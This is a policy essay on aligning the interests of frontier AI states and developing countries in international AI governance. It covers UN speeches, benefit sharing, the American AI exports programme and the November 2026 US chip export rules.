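# Aligning the interests of frontier AI states and developing countries in international AI governance

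## Which countries are meant, and what would it mean for their interests to align?

International AI governance is the set of rules, standards, institutions and informal understandings that states use to try to influence how AI is built and used across borders. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, which can write, program, translate and analyse. Most states have no such company, but their citizens, firms and ministries will still use these systems and will suffer some of the harm if the systems fail or someone uses them maliciously. Governments with and without these companies want different things from international rules, and it is an open question whether any set of rules would suit both groups.

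The question has some urgency because a minority of states has written most of the rules so far. The usual evidence is a count in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group the UN set up in October 2023. The group checked which countries had joined each of a sample of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and of the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Seven countries had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none.

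| UN regional group | Countries in the group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |

The figure of seven is not very informative. The seven countries are the members of the G7, and because one of the sampled documents is a G7 statement, hardly any other country could have reached a full score. China is not among them, though it builds some of the world's best models. The figure of 118 is more informative because at least some of the documents were open to non-members. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay as countries that adhere to the OECD principles without belonging to the OECD. Still, the count leaves out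 UN instruments and purely regional ones, and it measures signatures, though a government may sign a text it had no part in writing.

Developing countries have taken part in more international AI talks since 2024, but that is weak evidence that they have more influence. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in its series held in a Global Majority country (Tech Policy Press, *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*). In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where all 193 member states had a seat (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Developing countries are also writing more policy at home; emerging economies produced more than half of the new national AI strategies adopted in 2024 (Stanford HAI, *Policy and Governance*). There has been less change in binding rules. Five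 Latin American states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, the first binding treaty on AI, but as of July 2025 Okolo and Raji found no Global Majority country among its signatories. In November 2026, Vashistha (2026) argued in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the world outside the two leading powers still has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it.

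### Two groups of countries, and the cases in between

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines frontier AI states as countries that host companies "developing the most advanced, general-purpose models". In January 2025, it placed the United States and China in this group and described companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as trying to reach that level.

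The definition depends on where a company is based because, as the Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) points out, a government with legal authority over a company has authority over the company's models wherever they run.

In late 2026 the frontier AI states are still the United States and China. American developers released 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese developers 30, while South Korea came third with 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey. These counts don't measure quality, but quality figures also support naming these two countries. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The two countries also host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability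 club*. In September 2026 Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concluded that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities on its own.

From here on, "developing country" means a country that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. Each July the Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person, which is roughly the average yearly income of a country's residents. Dennis and colleagues put the upper limit for middle-income countries at $14,005, using figures for 2023. The limit for the year from July 2026 is $14,375, according to Shankar IAS Parliament's *World Bank Income Classification 2026* (2026), an Indian exam-preparation guide.

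Income class is a statistical category, so a country can change class because its data were revised. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Togo moved up a class in 2026 mainly because a census had cut the estimate of its population by 11.7%, which raised its estimated income per person.

China meets both definitions. It hosts frontier companies, and it is still an upper-middle-income country, as Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Mapped* notes. Hosting matters more than income when the question is who controls the models, so China belongs with the frontier AI states. But China also presents itself as a fellow developing country, which the United States cannot do.

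Three other countries fall somewhere in between.

- **India** is a lower-middle-income country with a large pool of AI talent and a national programme that builds applications on freely available models. It is a developing country with more to bargain with than most.
- **The UAE** is rich, so it is not a developing country, and it has built its own models. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, ranked the UAE's Falcon H1 first among "sovereign" language models in 2026, as reported in UDN's *Sovereign AI 發展進入新階段 模型競爭延伸至 AI 基礎建設*. Counterpoint also observed that most developers of such models still run on chips from the American company Nvidia.
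- **France** is a high-income country whose companies are pursuing the frontier, and it is one of the seven countries in the UN count. It has had a voice in the rules without leading the technology.

*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experiences of India and the UAE that complete independence is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

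Writers use several other names for the countries outside the frontier, and these names cover different sets of countries. "Global South" is a political label with no agreed list of members. The Group of 77 is a negotiating bloc that developing countries formed at the UN in 1964. It now has more than 130 members, including rich states such as Singapore and the UAE, and usually negotiates together with China. "Global Majority", as Okolo and Raji use it, covers countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania with a history of economic marginalisation and racialisation. They include China and Saudi Arabia, a high-income country. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) uses "Global AI Majority", which includes parts of Eastern Europe. A statistic about one of these groups may therefore not hold for another, and a claim about what "the Global South" wants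 leaves unclear which countries it covers.

### Access, safety and security

Access means being able to use or build AI. The most obvious obstacle is price. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month worldwide, and Dennis and colleagues calculate that a year's subscription would cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country.

Forms of access also differ in who keeps control. Most people use an application, such as a chatbot in a browser. A business or ministry that wants to build its own service can connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send requests to a model running on the developer's machines. In both cases the developer can monitor use, raise the price or switch the service off. According to the Atlantic Council, American export controls led the developer Anthropic to disable its two most capable models worldwide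 in June 2026. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training has produced, and anyone can download them and run the model. Nobody can recall the copies, so users who have downloaded the model keep it even if it is later found to be dangerous.

Even a free model needs machines to run on. The word for this is compute: the specialised chips, and the data centres full of them, that developers use to train models and then to run them. One estimate in Dennis and colleagues puts the compute for training GPT-4 at $78 million and for Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. The UN AI Advisory Body reported in 2024 that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models. (It presumably did not count China as a developing country.)

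Safety means preventing unintended harm from systems that fail, misbehave or escape their operators' control. An AI medical assistant trained mostly on American clinical records that gives bad advice to patients in Amman is an example of a safety failure. Security means preventing deliberate harm through theft, misuse or attack, such as when a criminal gang uses a model to break into a central bank's payment system or a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights. Some definitions of safety are wider. The one in the Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* also covers harm to democratic institutions and requires systems to work "securely". It is better to keep safety and security separate, since governments often care about one much more than the other.

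The same AI system can serve all three aims or damage them. For example, a health ministry with access to a model that is good at finding software flaws can repair its hospital network before anyone attacks it. This makes the country more secure, and its neighbours too if the attack would have spread. A gang with the same access can find and exploit the same flaws. And if the model runs with too much freedom and too little supervision, it may bring down the hospital network by accident. Technology of this kind is called dual-use. This is why "more access" and "more security" so often look like opposites from Washington or Beijing, and Adan and colleagues trace the restrictive policies of frontier AI states to it.

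### What it means for interests to align

Adan and colleagues list "interest alignment" as one of three remedies for this dilemma, along with wider participation and safety assurance. The interests of two sides align when each side, judging by its own aims, does better under a common arrangement than outside it. What a state could get without the arrangement, perhaps from a rival supplier or an open-weight model, is its outside option. Even a deal that doubles one side's gains does not align their interests if the other side would be better off without it. Interest alignment is unrelated to "AI alignment", the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

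Under this definition, governments' interests can align even if their values differ. The United States shares data on the position of objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. Dennis and colleagues use this as an example of sharing where trust is low. The two governments disagree about a great deal, but neither wants more debris in orbit. Interests can also align when governments have different aims. One government might want cheap diagnosis of crop disease while the other wants to keep its chips away from a rival, and a single agreement could give both what they want.

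Consent under pressure is harder to distinguish from alignment, because the country signs the agreement in both cases. Suppose a country gets 10 units of benefit a year from a foreign AI service. The supplier's government proposes an agreement that would give the country 6, and threatens to cut off the service if it refuses, which would leave it with 2. The country signs because 6 is better than 2, but it is 4 units worse off than before the proposal. Interests seem to align only if we compare the agreement with what would happen if the threat were carried out. We should instead compare it with the situation before the threat, because otherwise any sufficiently severe threat would create alignment. ECFR contends that the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, a close ally with considerably more leverage than most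 developing countries.

The case is less clear if the supplier was providing the service as a favour, because its government can say that it has taken away nothing it owed.

### Benefit sharing and the motives behind it

Frontier AI states can offer developing countries benefit sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to widen or speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits, whether by sharing the inputs to AI, the systems themselves or the revenue from them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes two arguments for it. The first is that sharing is owed, because everyone bears some risk from AI and should get some of the benefit. The second is that sharing can be one half of a deal, as in the Nagoya Protocol, under which, roughly speaking, countries are paid for their genetic resources. Interest alignment has more to do with the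 second argument, which works even on a government that feels no obligation to share.

Dennis and colleagues find three motives in the calls for benefit sharing.

The first is growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could raise productivity and improve public services in their countries. It could also hurt those countries, since many of them compete on cheap labour, which AI may make less important. Markets may not spread the benefits unaided. Software is easy to distribute, and most of the well-known chatbots are already available almost everywhere, but about a third of the world, by the report's figures, has no reliable internet connection and so cannot use them.

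The second motive is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own aims and without undue outside control. The fear is that hospitals, banks and schools will come to depend on systems that a foreign government can influence, which would give that government leverage over the country, much as an oil supplier has. Sharing could reduce this dependence by building up local skills and computing power. It could also increase dependence if the giver withdraws what it promised after the recipient has come to rely on it, or requires the recipient to use only the giver's cloud services.

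The third motive is geopolitical. A frontier AI state may share in order to get other countries to adopt safety standards, to give them less reason to race for dangerous capabilities of their own, to strengthen defences that protect everyone, or to win partners against a rival.

Dennis and colleagues take the giver's perspective when they call the first two motives altruistic and contrast them with the third. For the recipient, growth and self-determination are ordinary national interests. Aligning interests is difficult mostly because a frontier AI state acting on the third motive would have to satisfy a developing country pursuing the first two. Growth seems easier to supply, since a giver can often sell its products and help a foreign economy at the same time. Self-determination seems harder, because sharing attracts a geopolitically minded giver by offering leverage over the recipient,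 and the recipient wants to be free of that leverage.

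## What do developing countries want from AI governance, and do they agree with one another?

Dennis and colleagues write that countries that receive AI's benefits through benefit sharing want growth and technological self-determination. Both aims came up often in what developing countries' governments said about AI at the United Nations in September 2026. These governments agreed much less on whether anyone should slow or regulate AI.

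Most of the speeches come from the General Debate, in which heads of state and ministers address the UN General Assembly each September. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate, said at its close that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The count includes rich delegations, and the 2022 debate took place two months before ChatGPT came out. AI has become a common topic in these speeches, but the count doesn't show what the speakers want.

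### A say in the rules and a share of the industry

Many governments asked for a part in writing the rules. The Security Council held a session on AI in the same week, with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic present. There the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DR Congo) said that developing countries should not be "mere users" of technology from elsewhere, or receive standards that they had hardly helped to shape. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected statements from eleven governments, several of which made the same request. South Africa's foreign minister wanted an African stake in the rules, and Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, gave the most general version: AI will affect every state, so every state should have had the opportunity to shape the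 rules. (Barbados is a high-income country by the World Bank's classes, but it belongs to the Group of 77, and poorer members make the same argument.)

Some of these requests would require more of a frontier AI state than others. An opportunity to shape the rules could mean a seat in a discussion, which the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance already gives every country. A convention would bind the states that ratify it, so the United States would have to accept limits on its own companies or stay out. Most of the speakers did not say how much influence would be enough.

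The other common request was for help using and building AI. Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. DR Congo's prime minister backed a proposed fund for capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country needs to use, build or regulate AI. Laos wanted AI to build local technical capacity, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*.

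How urgently developing countries need AI depends on how much it could do for their economies, and forecasts differ enormously. In August 2026 the World Bank said that developing countries could use AI to fit a hundred years of development into ten, if they soon fix their shortages of electricity, internet connections and skills. A month earlier, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had said that AI could raise Sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over the next decade under the right circumstances. The Straits Times reports both forecasts. The IMF's figure works out to about 0.4% a year, which would be welcome but is far less than a century of development in a decade. A government that believes the World Bank has far more reason to resist any delay in getting AI than one that believes the IMF.

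Some governments want a larger role in the AI industry, beyond access to its products. Malaysia's foreign minister told the Assembly that the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions. He objected to developing countries supplying the water, energy and land while most of the economic gains go elsewhere. DR Congo and South Africa connected AI to the critical minerals they mine, and South Africa wants more of those minerals processed in Africa.

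In a speech quoted in NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem*, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deployment strategies in line with its own goals. He also raised concern about harm, complaining that misuse of AI was "sharpening bias". A year earlier, an Indian diplomat had told the Security Council that India wanted governance and standards that address risks, promote innovation and make the benefits accessible to all (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*).

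Affordable access and national models are very different requests. A frontier AI state could meet much of Bangladesh's request with cheap subscriptions and training courses, and its companies would gain customers. India's request involves chips, data centres and the freedom to set its own rules for what it builds. Cheap subscriptions to an American chatbot would do little to meet India's request and might take users away from Indian models.

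### Whether to slow or regulate AI

Argentina took the most permissive position of the governments in Jahangir and Hendrix's collection. President Javier Milei argued that government control over AI innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised to offer tax incentives, limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and avoid pre-emptive regulation. This looks like a plan to attract investment. If so, Argentina could gain from strict rules in other countries, since companies would have more reason to move to Argentina, but it would lose that advantage under international rules that applied everywhere.

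Nigeria appears close to Argentina because of one sentence: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Vice President Kashim Shettima read it on behalf of President Bola Tinubu. Jahangir and Hendrix describe it as pushing back against a "risk-first approach", but the full speech, in allAfrica's *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), is milder. Shettima compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an assailant's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and attributes much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people. He doesn't say that AI should go unregulated. He also names cyberattacks among the dangers that no country can deal with alone, and calls for governments to exchange intelligence.

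Nigeria had also called for ethical AI standards at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 (Riliwan, 2025), so it seems to object to fear as the starting point rather than to rules. The knife comparison works for misuse, but not for systems that escape their operators' control, because a knife does nothing by itself.

Nigeria also presents itself, at least in this speech, as a partner for investors in AI but as a claimant on climate change. It asks for technology transfer, capacity-building and finance on climate, and says that the energy transition should reflect historical responsibility. It makes no similar requests on AI. Instead, it lists its own investments in broadband, research and start-ups, and invites the world to work with its young people.

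Pakistan was more willing to accept limits. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must stay in control of how AI systems are structured and must limit the speed and nature of their future capabilities, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Most governments have not gone that far. But he added that controlling the pace of frontier AI must not become a new form of gatekeeping, in which a few countries set the speed and use restrictions to hold everyone else back. He wanted these decisions made in UN forums where all countries can participate.

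Pakistan has called for limits on military AI. In September 2025 its defence minister called for a ban on military applications of AI without meaningful human control, and pointed to the use of autonomous munitions in Pakistan's four-day conflict with India that May, according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. In November 2026 its ambassador said that humans must keep control of decisions on nuclear weapons and that nobody should use AI to target nuclear command systems, as News' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reports. Both Pakistan and India have nuclear weapons, but India has far more AI talent, so Pakistan has good reason to want limits on military AI and to worry that limits on civilian AI would keep it behind India.

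Finland and Norway sought support for stricter control on 21 September, when they launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They called for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and asked governments to explore an international institution. The Norwegian government says that 22 leaders supported the call at launch. Roughly 130 countries are low- or middle-income, so even if all 22 leaders came from such countries, more than a hundred others were not among the supporters. Their absence is weak evidence of opposition, because Finland and Norway may not have approached them, and a government that agrees with Mottley could like every measure in the text and still object that two rich countries wrote it.

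### What the submissions to the Global Dialogue can show

The Global Dialogue's organisers asked governments and other groups the same questions. Between January and July 2026 they held thematic, regional and virtual consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals in every regional group. According to IT-Online, a South African technology news site, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

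This finding contrasts governments with all the other groups. Governments of all income levels could take part, and the result that IT-Online reports does not separate them by income. The other groups included companies, universities and civil society from both the South and the North. The data therefore cannot show that developing countries want capacity while people in rich countries worry about safety.

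Capacity-building's first place probably means that more respondents selected it than any other theme. The form, which the submission of the OECD (2026) reproduces, let respondents select up to four priorities from a list of themes in the General Assembly's resolution, but didn't ask them to put their choices in order. The themes included "AI capacity-building", "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", human rights, and transparency and oversight. If 60 governments answered, and 50 selected capacity-building and 48 selected safety, capacity-building would come first even though at least 38 governments had selected both.

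It is also unclear how the ranking would change if we could exclude rich governments. They may have chosen safety more often, in which case developing countries' preference for capacity-building is stronger than in the overall figure. But rich governments may also have favored capacity-building, since choosing it looks generous and commits them to nothing.

A country needs capacity to make AI safe, which is a deeper problem with setting the two themes against each other. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), writing from Asia, call capacity-building the foundation of AI governance, by which they mean trained regulators, judges, auditors and procurement officials, along with tools for testing systems in local languages. If a regulator in Southeast Asia cannot evaluate a frontier model, they argue, harms there go undetected,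 and this affects other countries too because companies deploy the same systems worldwide. They also say that a government without its own experts cannot negotiate confidently with the companies that supply frontier models, and may end up leaving its lawmaking to foreign consultants. On this view, a government that selects capacity-building may be asking for both safety and bargaining power.

Bąk and colleagues regard extreme risks as a concern for developing countries too. They want the Dialogue to set up a permanent group on catastrophic and existential risk, with members from all regions and the power to commission independent assessments. They say policymakers in their region have barely begun to discuss such risks because they are busy trying to keep up with foreign technology. A government that says little about catastrophic risk may therefore have had no time or staff to form a view.

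Not all capacity-building is about safety. Teaching civil servants to use a chatbot and subsidising a data centre both count as capacity-building, but neither necessarily makes anyone safer. If a government only ticks "capacity-building" on a form, readers can't tell whether it wants auditors or chips.

### Civil society groups with other priorities

Civil society groups in developing countries often ask for capacity-building too, but they want some of it to go to people who would monitor the government. The Global South Alliance's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026) calls for funding for independent audits and regional testing centres, led by institutions and civil society organisations from developing countries, to check AI systems before they are used in welfare, migration, policing and other public services. Because governments run most of these services, they would often be the ones audited.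 A submission by the Delhi research centre CCG and the Global Network Initiative (CCG and GNI, 2026) also asks for funds for "governments and civic actors" and for mechanisms that hold member states as well as companies to their commitments.

In the speeches described above, no one asked for anything of this sort. Governments at the UN complained mostly about the power of foreign companies and foreign governments. A ministry that uses an AI system to decide who gets welfare payments can sincerely want independence from American suppliers without wanting a local group to inspect the system.

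The disagreement over the industry is sharper. In July 2026 the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) called on the Dialogue to end "AI extractivism", meaning an AI economy that relies on the South for badly paid data work, minerals, land, energy and water but gives it little power or benefit in return. Malaysia's complaint about data centres is similar. But South Africa and DR Congo want to earn more from their minerals, which could be done with much more mining. A community next to a cobalt mine might not notice much difference if the cobalt were also processed in Congo. Argentina's policy of limited liability is almost the opposite of the statement's demand that the Dialogue address "corporate impunity".

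The two networks also want AI governance to adopt a principle from climate negotiations, common but differentiated responsibilities. It holds that all states share a duty, but that those who did more to cause the problem, or can do more about it, should carry more of the burden. The Global Digital Justice Forum's own submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), proposes it as a basic norm for AI governance, on the ground that the South has borne most of the long-term consequences of extraction in the digital economy. The principle would make benefit sharing an obligation for frontier AI states, rather than a favour or one side of a deal.

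Organised groups like these have their own politics and are not a sample of public opinion. A shopkeeper in Lagos, for example, may care more about a cheap and reliable chatbot than about extractivism. But their submissions still show that a deal can satisfy a government without satisfying people who will live with its results.

### Why governments differ, and whether the Global South is a bloc

Income explains some of what governments ask for but little of what they think about regulation. Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh all have low average incomes, but in September Nigeria warned against paranoia, Pakistan conditionally accepted the case for limits, and Bangladesh concentrated on access. Argentina and South Africa are considerably richer, and they also differ. Argentina wants as few rules as possible, while South Africa wants Africa to help write them.

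Regime type explains even less about countries' public positions. Laos, a one-party state, wants AI to respect national development priorities, and India, a democracy, says almost the same about national models. Differences between regimes probably matter more on subjects that ministers tend to avoid at the UN, such as surveillance of their own citizens.

Ties to Washington or Beijing could explain a few countries' positions, but other causes probably matter more. Milei is a political ally of Donald Trump, who dismissed AI risks as a "hoax" and told the Assembly that people exaggerate them as they do climate change. But Milei is also a libertarian and would very likely oppose regulation without Trump's example. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which China initiated, and Dar praised it in the same speech. But Pakistan's views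 on military AI have more to do with India than with China.

What a country already has to offer is a better guide to what it wants. India has engineers and a national AI programme, and it wants room for national models. DR Congo has cobalt, Malaysia has data centres, and Nigeria has a large, young workforce that it invites the world to hire and fund. In its speech, each government asks, more or less, for a better return on its own asset. This pattern comes from a handful of speeches, quoted by journalists who were presumably looking for contrasts, so it may not hold for all the delegations that raised AI.

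The Global South comes close to acting as a bloc on participation, because a government gives up nothing by asking for a seat and opposes none of its partners. But the bloc is hard to separate from other countries even on this issue. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, so rich countries accepted the principle as well. Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026) reports that Jaishankar chaired a meeting of Global South countries during the September session, but the organisers had billed it as a meeting of "like-minded" ones.

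Developing countries do not form a bloc on the content of the rules. Belize's prime minister said that national laws alone cannot regulate a technology that crosses every border, and warned that bad governance could leave developing countries dependent on others' technology and rules. His position on the need for international rules is much closer to Germany's than to Argentina's. Germany's foreign minister asked for common safety requirements for the most capable models. That same week, India, Brazil, Kenya and Barbados signed a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform with the EU, Canada and Australia.

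Because developing countries want different things, a frontier AI state that wants an agreement doesn't have to satisfy them all at once. It could offer Bangladesh cheap access, Malaysia a research laboratory next to the data centre and India a supply of chips. Separate deals would be quicker than a treaty, but they would leave out countries with little to offer in return, and those countries most need the joint voice in the rules that Mottley asked for.

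## What do the United States and China want from developing countries?

The United States mainly wants developing countries to buy American AI and to keep American chips away from Chinese companies. China also wants customers, but it puts more effort into winning support for its ideas about global AI governance. Neither country's published terms make its help depend on whether the recipient uses AI safely.

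### What developing countries have to offer

A frontier AI state that shares AI can help its companies get established in growing markets, according to Dennis and colleagues. The recipients may also help it enforce export controls, protect its companies' data and intellectual property, and back the international rules it prefers. Developing countries can also supply physical inputs, such as land, energy and minerals. Each of these gives them some leverage. The countries in the table are only examples.

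| What a frontier AI state can gain | What a developing country can do with it | Countries with this leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and users | Favour a rival supplier, or buy from both | India, Brazil, Indonesia |
| Enforcement of export controls | Inspect data centres and shipments, or look away | Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia |
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | Accept or refuse limits on what local developers build | India, and few others at present |
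| Diplomatic support | Vote, sign declarations, join new organisations | All of them, including small states such as Laos |
| Data-centre sites and energy | Grant or refuse land, power and permits | Malaysia, Brazil |
| Minerals | Restrict exports, or insist on processing at home | DR Congo, South Africa |
| Data | Decide whether health records, speech recordings and so on may leave the country | India, Nigeria |

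India has the most leverage as a market. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) calls it the largest open market for the technology giants and the second-largest market for OpenAI, and suggests that India could use this position to demand access to frontier models and the means to build its own. To back up the demand, India would have to threaten to favour other suppliers. Its border dispute with China makes that threat less convincing than it would be from Brazil, at least if the other suppliers are Chinese.

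Minerals probably give developing countries less leverage than the speeches at the UN suggested. DR Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but most cobalt goes into batteries, so a cut in supply would hurt carmakers well before it hurt AI companies. The US government does care about materials, but the programme the State Department launched in August 2026 to speed up trade in AI-related materials is with America's allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

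With data-centre sites, leverage changes over time. Before construction, a company can choose between Malaysia and a dozen other places. Afterwards it cannot move the building, so the host government can raise the price of power or ask for more in return. But the host's leverage is limited because a data centre needs new chips every few years, and the American government decides who may buy most of the advanced ones.

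Diplomatic support is the only leverage that every country has, since Laos has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India. This support matters more to China, which wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, than to the United States, which doesn't want the UN to govern AI. A promise not to build dangerous models is worth little at the moment, because most developing countries could not build them.

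### American policy from the diffusion rule to export packages

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of some models. It sorted countries into tiers. The top tier was 18 close partners, none of them a developing country. Countries under an American arms embargo were in the bottom tier, and most others, including India and Brazil, were in the middle with a quota on chips.

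*The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) identifies three aims of the rule: controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals between governments. The leverage came from the quotas, which governments in the middle tier could increase by agreeing with Washington on export controls and technology security. This would have been conditional access on a very large scale, although the conditions covered theft and smuggling, not accidents.

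Critics thought the rule would drive customers away. From the New World's *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion* argued that it would hurt Americans much more than China, and would weaken ties with developing countries just as they were making AI infrastructure decisions that would last for decades. In May 2025, after protests from industry and partner countries, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It didn't formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

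The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took a new approach, proposing to sell the whole American AI "stack", from chips to applications, to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. It also called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. An executive order that month created the American AI Exports Program, which the administration now calls the American SI Exports Program because it prefers the term "super intelligence".

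The programme works through consortia of companies that put together packages for foreign buyers. A full package has five layers: hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries. It must exclude Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Approved consortia get priority when they apply for export licences, easier access to federal credit and help from American diplomats. In return, the government hopes that the next generation of AI infrastructure abroad will rest on "American technology, standards, and values" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). The packages are for "trusted foreign buyers", according to the department's International Trade Administration, which runs the programme.

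On 16 November 2026, sixteen months after the executive order, the department announced the first 33 consortia, after receiving 78 applications. According to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 19 companies lead them, and selection brings government support but no export contract. The announcement reported no deliveries. A second route, which opened for applications on 30 November, is for consortia that form around a particular deal. They need to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

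How much the programme helps poorer countries depends on whether it pays for anything that companies would not have sold anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could become a way of approving deals that industry would have pursued regardless. Microsoft can find customers in Brazil without federal help, but a supplier might well need subsidised credit to build anything in Malawi. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had advised the government to spend public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not deliver, and to concentrate on "swing markets" where companies invest less than American interests would justify (CNAS, 2025). Size is another problem. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* points out that many developing countries need something much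 smaller than a data centre, but still matter as future customers and as possible footholds for Chinese competitors.

Supporters of the programme expect early sales to lead to later ones. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts that the country with the largest ecosystem will win the AI race. Its example is CUDA, the software that Nvidia ties to its chips and that researchers and companies prefer. A university that teaches its students to program in CUDA will probably buy Nvidia chips again. The prospect of repeat sales gives the United States a reason to sell early and developing countries a reason to ask for a good price at the start.

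### The chip rules of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, says that the United States wants the world to adopt its technology while making sure that nobody exploits it against American security (BIS (2026)). A new rule on advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the announcement of the consortia, addresses the security aim.

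The first part of the BIS rule requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. All but Singapore are developing countries. About 40 countries already faced such a requirement, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The stated reason for adding the five is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up in China, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. BIS can add more countries later.

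Recipients in those countries can still get chips if they are granted a licence, but not all of them need one. Those with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian company there has to apply for one. This gives American companies an advantage over local ones and makes it harder for countries like Brazil and Indonesia to own the compute on their territory.

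The second part of the rule closes a gap that had opened after May 2025. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could rent time on them in countries such as Singapore, where data centres had multiplied. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of computing power ("total processing performance") to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts this threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

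Malaysia bears much of the burden of a rule whose main purpose is to weaken China. Its data centres may lose Chinese customers, and they have to find out who ultimately owns the customers they keep. The Commerce Department has also said it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which is the kind of enforcement help Washington wants. Neither government has announced any benefit to Malaysia in return.

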